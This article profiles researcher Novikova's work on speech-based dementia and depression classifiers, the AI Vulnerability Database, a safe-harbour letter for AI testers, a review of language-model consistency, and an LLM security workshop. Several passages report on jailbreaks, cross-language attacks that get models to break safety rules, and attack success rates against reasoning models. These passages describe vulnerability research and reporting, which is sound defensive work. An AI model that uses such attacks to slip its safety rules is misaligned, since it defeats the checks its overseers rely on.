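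The other 17 tests added a sentence based on PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire about nine symptoms of depression. For example, adding "I feel tired all the time" should not make a model much less confident that the writer is depressed. In the most worrying failures, the added sentence expressed a wish to die, and RoBERTa became clearly less confident that the writer was depressed in 22% to 27% of cases. All three models had their lowest average pass rate on suicidal thoughts, though only BERT was far worse on them (56%) than on other symptoms (67% to 69%).

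Ordinary test scores had almost no correlation with the results of the symptom tests, so they did not reveal these failures. They also predicted performance on new data poorly. RoBERTa had an F1 of 100% on the smaller set of tweets, but the same model scored 13% on the interviews.

Novikova and Shkaruta then added the sentences from the worst-performing tests to the training texts. F1 on unfamiliar data rose in all 14 comparisons, by 1 to 54 percentage points. The largest gain, from 12% to 66%, may mainly reflect the model learning to label more texts as depressed. Half of these tweets come from depressed people, so a model that labels every tweet as depressed would get an F1 of 67%.

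### Other languages, depression scores and duplicate patients

Most recordings for this kind of research are in English. In *Cross-Language Aphasia Detection using Optimal Transport Domain Adaptation*, Balagopalan, Novikova and colleagues (2019) tried to use a model trained on English to detect aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke, in French and Mandarin speakers. They described each speaker by the proportions of eight word classes, such as nouns and verbs. Because these proportions differ between languages, they used transcripts of TED talks to learn a mapping that shifts the French or Mandarin proportions towards the English ones with as little total movement as possible.

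The best F1 score rose from 77% to 87% in French and from 60% to 69% in Mandarin, compared with models trained only on the small samples in each language. Without the mapping, the English model put every Mandarin speaker in the same class. The test sets had only 24 French and 60 Mandarin samples, and a simpler method reached 86% in French. A 2024 study of Icelandic speakers, with Novikova among its ten authors, translated transcripts into English instead. Only some word classes kept similar proportions after translation.

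For depression, small samples were a problem even in English. For *DEPAC*, Tasnim, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2023) collected 2,674 recordings from 571 online workers in the United States and Canada, who did five speaking tasks and filled in questionnaires on depression and anxiety. Speech-based models that used all five tasks predicted depression scores with a typical error of about 5.4 points. The best single-task model, which used recordings of people listing good things they expected to happen, had an error of 5.2. A model given only a person's age, gender and education did equally well. The scores had a standard deviation of 5.6 on a slightly longer version of the scale, so all these models were only slightly better than predicting the average score for everyone.

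Winterlight also worked on detecting people who enrol twice in drug trials, often for the money. In *Factors Affecting the Performance of Automated Speaker Verification in Alzheimer's Disease Clinical Trials*, Ehghaghi, Stanojevic and colleagues (2023) tested whether software could catch them by voice. They used 7,084 recordings of 659 trial participants and an existing Nvidia model that measures how similar two voices are. Its equal error rate was 3.1%, which means it missed 3.1% of same-speaker pairs and wrongly matched 3.1% of different-speaker pairs.

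That is accurate for one comparison, but a trial requires many. If staff compared a new patient's voice with 658 others at this setting, they could expect about 20 false matches. A stricter setting would reduce these but miss more real duplicates. Errors were more common among people over 70 (4.2%) than among younger people (3.6%), and tended to increase with noise and disease severity.

### How far the evidence goes

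Most of the dementia results are based on only one task, describing a picture, and the 156 ADReSS speakers come from recordings that the University of Pittsburgh made between 1983 and 1988. Half of those speakers had Alzheimer's disease, compared with about one in 14 people over 65. If BERT's test results held for 1,400 people over 65, it would flag about 88 of the 100 with the disease, but also about 270 healthy people. Only about a quarter of the people flagged would be ill, so BERT could at most be used to select people for further examination.

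Most of the authors worked for the company that sold the technology, which gave them a reason to prefer good results. Outsiders also cannot easily check the studies of depression scores and duplicate patients, because the recordings are proprietary. But the ADReSS organisers scored the test predictions, so Winterlight's researchers could not adjust their models to the answers. Those researchers also published findings unfavourable to their product, including the damage from speech recognition errors and depression models that did no better than basic demographic data.

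Later research supports the claim that BERT can handle changes in wording. In *Beyond surface form*, Phelps, Wilkens and colleagues (2025) had a large language model rewrite the ADReSS transcripts as summaries or lists of scenes, changing most of the words and grammar but keeping the meaning. A BERT classifier trained on the rewritten texts scored within about 0.1 of the original F1. Much of the evidence of disease is therefore in the meaning of a description.

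The study also shows that the standard experiment had changed little by December 2025. Phelps and colleagues still used the same 156 speakers and took their method from *To BERT or Not To BERT*. They report that large models such as GPT-4 have had limited success when researchers simply asked them for a diagnosis, but that combining GPT-4's ratings of a transcript with older features improved results. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this does not settle what the much stronger models of 2026 could do. Privacy rules slow such tests, because the ADReSS data agreement bars researchers from sending the transcripts to outside companies' models.

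Commercially, the technology is used mainly in drug trials, where doctors have already diagnosed the patients and the software only has to track how they change. Later in 2023, Cambridge Cognition announced a contract worth about £1 million, its first to combine Winterlight's speech tests with its own touch-screen tests, according to Shares Magazine.

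## The AI Vulnerability Database, consistency research and Vanguard

Novikova's work on unreliable medical classifiers led her to study how AI systems fail more broadly. While still at Cambridge Cognition, she was also Science Lead of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), according to her Underline profile. ARVA's main project is the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which began in 2022, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Vulnerability Database (AVID)* (2025). The call for papers for the LLMSEC workshop, with submissions due in April 2025, gives her the same title. She therefore took the post between 2022 and early 2025, probably in the earlier part of that range, given the Underline profile.

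AVID was meant to fill a gap between existing collections. Security specialists already had CVEs, which are numbered public records of software flaws. MITRE ATLAS catalogues deliberate attacks on AI, and the AI Incident Database collects failures of AI products in use. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, AVID also covers unintentional failures, including demographic bias, poor data and "high sensitivity of a model to small changes in the input data". Novikova had tested dementia classifiers for that kind of sensitivity at Winterlight.

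### How a failure becomes a record

Anyone can report a failure through an online form or by proposing a change to AVID's files on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Users of garak, a program that scans language models for weaknesses, can also convert its results into AVID reports automatically, according to garak's *Reporting hits*. A good submission identifies the model and the data, explains the measurement and lists any known remedy.

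ModsysML's *AI Vulnerability Database (AVID)*, a guide for users of a separate evaluation tool, describes what happened next under the original system:

1. An editor put the submission into AVID's standard format and posted it for review.
2. The editor checked and corrected it, assigned categories and added it to the database as a report.
3. The editor turned the report into a new vulnerability or merged it with an existing one.
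4. A webmaster published the results on the website.

None of these steps repeats the submitter's test, so a record's reliability depends on the submitter's evidence. AVID grades that evidence in its *Base Classes*, where an "issue" is a qualitative finding from one or a few samples and an "advisory" is one from several incidents. A "measurement" has data and a metric, and a "detection" is a measurement that crosses a threshold or passes a statistical test. For example, one offensive reply from a chatbot would be an issue, and a bias score over a thousand replies would be a measurement.

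In the database, a report describes one occurrence of a failure, and a vulnerability describes a recurring failure. AVID (2022) published the first vulnerability, gender bias in the language model BERT, on 23 December 2022. Novikova had adapted BERT to detect dementia. Two detection reports support the vulnerability. One used a metric called HONEST, and the other had BERT fill in missing pronouns in WinoBias, a set of sentences about people in various professions. Harry Saini of AVID and Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face are credited with both the vulnerability and the WinoBias report.

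The WinoBias report calls the bias significant but gives no figure for its size. A developer who wanted to know whether another model was less biased would have to follow the links to the original test.

Editors originally sorted every record into one or more of three categories, security, ethics and performance. This classification was for auditors assessing a system's risks. The BERT record is under ethics, in the group fairness subcategory. A second classification, for developers building a system, placed each failure at one of six stages of development, from understanding the business problem to deployment.

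The database started small, with 13 vulnerabilities and 5 reports in its first release, according to Majumdar's *Introducing AVID v0.1*. If each report supported one vulnerability, at least eight vulnerabilities had no supporting report.

### The 2026 rebuild

Subho Majumdar, one of AVID's founders, also announced its largest revision in *What's New in AVID*. He gives no date, but the rebuilt database contains reports from 20 February 2026. No source credits the revision to Novikova.

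AVID now covers only general-purpose AI: models such as GPT and Claude, the software developers use to build on them, and the resulting applications and agents. Majumdar says the scope changed because many serious failures now occur in whole systems rather than single models. AVID keeps records from before 2025 as "legacy entries".

The release added 277 reports, most of them from outside collections. Some are CVEs for AI software, such as a flaw in DB-GPT that gives access to files outside the intended folder. Others describe jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. But the number of reports is a poor guide to the number of different failures. AVID's *Database* lists at least 51 reports from garak's tests of one model, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2, with a separate report for each test.

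The vulnerability entries were meant to group such reports, but AVID has stopped adding new entries because, Majumdar writes, there is no broadly agreed definition of an AI vulnerability. Agreement is difficult because the new reports cover different kinds of problem. The DB-GPT flaw is an ordinary programming error, which a developer can correct in the next version. A jailbreak exploits how a model responds to language, and blocking one wording may leave others that work. By stopping the entries, AVID avoids adopting a definition too early, but readers now have to work out which of the many jailbreak reports describe the same weakness.

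AVID also stopped relying on a single classification. Its security, ethics and performance categories are now one of several schemes in a library, so a security team can use CVSS, a standard severity score for software flaws, while a policy team applies its own categories to the same evidence.

Collecting reports has become easier too. AVID's software can import a CVE by its number, and an AI agent can draft a report from a web address. This could help volunteers keep up, but the records may still be incomplete or wrong. IBM reports that flaws in OpenClaw, an AI agent, have appeared faster than the CVE system could number them. AVID's OpenClaw reports come from published CVEs, so they would miss the unnumbered flaws. Automatic drafting also makes bad reports easier to submit. OECD's *AI Tools Uncover Critical Linux and OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes invalid AI-written reports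 overwhelming bug bounty programmes, which pay people who find flaws.

### Protection for people who test AI

Outsiders who look for such failures can get into trouble for it. Novikova was one of seven signatories of *ARVA Announces Support for Open Letter on Voluntary Safe Harbor Protections*, a statement by Blili-Hamelin, Anderson and colleagues. The open letter asked AI companies to promise not to punish people who test their systems in good faith. Borhane Blili-Hamelin, an ethicist at ARVA, co-wrote the letter, while Novikova is documented only as supporting it. The statement is undated, but its acknowledgements include a grant programme whose AVID project ran in 2023 and 2024.

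The signatories' main reason is that testing often breaks a company's terms of service. A researcher who tries to make a chatbot produce dangerous instructions may lose their account or face a lawsuit, and this risk may deter others. The signatories also argue that journalists, researchers and affected communities need to examine AI systems from outside, and that companies that start accepting outside reports can learn how to turn them into repairs. They also ask for fairer access to the systems.

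One objection is that good faith is hard to verify. Someone caught extracting instructions for a weapon could claim to have been testing the model, and a company that had promised not to suspend testers would have to investigate before acting. Conditions such as requiring testers to register or to report their findings privately could reduce this problem, but they would also exclude some people, and the letter's supporters wanted broader access.

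Reporting channels have since improved. In July 2026, Carnegie Mellon University described FLARE-AI, a website that turns a description of a flaw into a standard report and can send it to developers, government agencies and incident databases. Lauren McIlvenny, an adviser to the project, thinks many flaws have probably gone unreported because there was no formal system. Companies could still suspend testers for running the tests they report.

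### Types of consistency

A tester who gets a harmful or false answer once cannot know whether a slightly different question would produce it again. This is partly a question of consistency, which Novikova, Anderson and three colleagues reviewed in *Consistency in Language Models* (2025). Four of the five researchers were from ARVA. The review covers research from 2019 to 2025 on text-only models and includes no new experiments. Its main criticism is that researchers use "consistency" to mean different things or do not define it.

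They divide consistency into two groups. The first is based on the rules of formal logic. The table lists its main types, each with an invented example of a failure.

| Type | Rule | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Negational | A statement and its opposite get opposite answers | The model accepts both "the shop is open" and "the shop is not open" |
| Symmetric | Swapping two inputs does not change the answer | The model finds that text A means the same as text B, but not that B means the same as A |
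| Transitive | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C | The model accepts that poodles are dogs and dogs are animals, but denies that poodles are animals |
| Semantic | Inputs that mean the same get the same answer | The model gives two dates for one event when the wording of the question changes |

The second group covers all other types of consistency. Moral consistency means keeping compatible values across situations, and norm consistency means applying the same standards to similar cases. Factual consistency usually means that a summary does not contradict the document it summarises.

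The meanings of the terms vary even within the review. In one passage, "self-consistency" means that similar inputs produce similar explanations, and in a later one it means that a model's reasoning agrees with its final answer. A model could do well by one definition and badly by the other.

### Comparing answers in pairs

Researchers measure a model's consistency by rewording a question several times or by repeating it exactly. The second method depends on temperature, a setting that controls how often a model chooses less likely words. Novikova and colleagues warn that a high temperature can make a model look more inconsistent than it normally is.

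Most studies then compare the answers in pairs and average the results. For n answers there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the score is

C = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ s(i, j)

where s(i, j) is the similarity of answers i and j, and the sum covers every pair once.

Suppose a researcher asks a model what year the Titanic sank, wording the question three different ways, and the model answers 1912, 1912 and 1915. If s is 1 for matching answers and 0 for different ones, the score is 0.33 because only one of the three pairs matches, even though two of the three answers are right. If the model had answered 1915 every time, the score would be 1, but every answer would be wrong.

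The average also doesn't show how the answers are divided. Four answers split evenly between two dates make six pairs, two of which agree, so the score is again 0.33. Some researchers instead use semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. In its simplest form, it is 0 when all the answers agree, about 0.92 bits for the two-to-one split, and 1 bit for the even split. But three identical wrong answers get a perfect score on this measure too.

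The score also depends on how researchers measure similarity. Early consistency studies counted matching words, so they had the same weakness that Novikova and colleagues found in BLEU in 2017. Later studies compare meanings, often using another language model.

### Five requests, and a defence of inconsistency

Novikova and colleagues end their review by asking researchers to:

1. agree on standard definitions and types of consistency;
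2. build broad tests that cover many languages and compare answers between languages;
3. combine automatic metrics with human ratings;
4. study how consistency relates to accuracy, safety and helpfulness;
5. find efficient ways to make models more consistent without damaging their other abilities.

The second request has the most practical evidence. The review cites studies in which models gave different medical advice in different languages, or could more easily be prompted to break their safety rules in languages other than English, and testing only in English would miss both problems.

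The fourth and fifth rule out a trivial solution, a model that gives the same reply to every question and is therefore perfectly consistent but useless. Existing remedies mostly retrain a model on groups of matching answers or try to make its reasoning fit its conclusion. The review argues that these remedies treat symptoms, and it calls for research into what causes inconsistency inside a model.

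They also argue that inconsistency can be useful. Varied answers help with brainstorming, and a model may reasonably adapt its reply to the person asking. Contradictory answers might also encourage users to check what they read, which could help in teaching. This last benefit is less convincing, because most people ask a question once and never see the contradiction. A teacher or program would have to show them several answers.

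### Newer tests and two workshops

Derczynski, Novikova and Chen (2025) edited the *Proceedings of the First Workshop on LLM Security (LLMSEC)*, a collection of 15 papers on how people can make language models misbehave and how to prevent it. The workshop was held in Vienna in the summer of 2025.

In one of the papers, Zain Ul Abedin and colleagues inserted extra punctuation into mathematics problems without changing any words. All eight models they tested, including versions of Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek, did worse, and more punctuation generally meant more errors. This is a failure of semantic consistency, since the problems still meant the same thing. Kathleen Fraser and colleagues found that the results of safety tests also varied surprisingly when they made apparently unimportant changes to how they fine-tuned a model.

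Arjun Krishna and colleagues asked whether models trained to reason before answering are harder to attack. On average they were slightly harder, with attacks succeeding 42.5% of the time, compared with 45.5% for similar models without this training. But reasoning models were up to 32 percentage points worse against one type of attack and about 30 points better against another. All these tests used models available by mid-2025, so they are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

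Novikova also co-organised a 2025 workshop on human-centred evaluation and auditing of language models, a subject that continues her Edinburgh research on whether scores reflect what people think of a text. She wrote the workshop's description with eight others, and dblp lists it among the papers of CHI, a conference on how people use computers. She is also one of many co-authors on three large collaborations: BLOOM, an open multilingual language model; BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models; and INCLUDE, a set of exam questions in 44 languages.

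### Vanguard

The workshop version of the consistency paper lists Novikova at both ARVA and the investment company Vanguard, so she had probably joined Vanguard by mid-2025. She is a Principal AI/ML Scientist at the Vanguard Research Lab, which the company runs with the University of Toronto's computer science department. The lab's steering committee first met in person in June 2025.

The lab has four projects. One aims to match the training data of small language models to the tasks they will do, and another studies how models can infer causes from text. A third develops safeguards to keep conversational AI within the rules in high-stakes settings. The fourth tries to make such systems respond to a user's emotions. This resembles Novikova's doctoral research, except that there the robot expressed the emotion and a person had to recognise it. The lab does not state which project she works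 on and has not announced results from any of them.

Novikova appears to have kept her position in 2026, since the lab still listed her while advertising an event for November of that year. As of early March, dblp had no 2026 publications by her. Her most recent entry there was an October 2025 preprint on AfriCaption, a project on image captions in African languages, with Mardiyyah Oduwole as first author.
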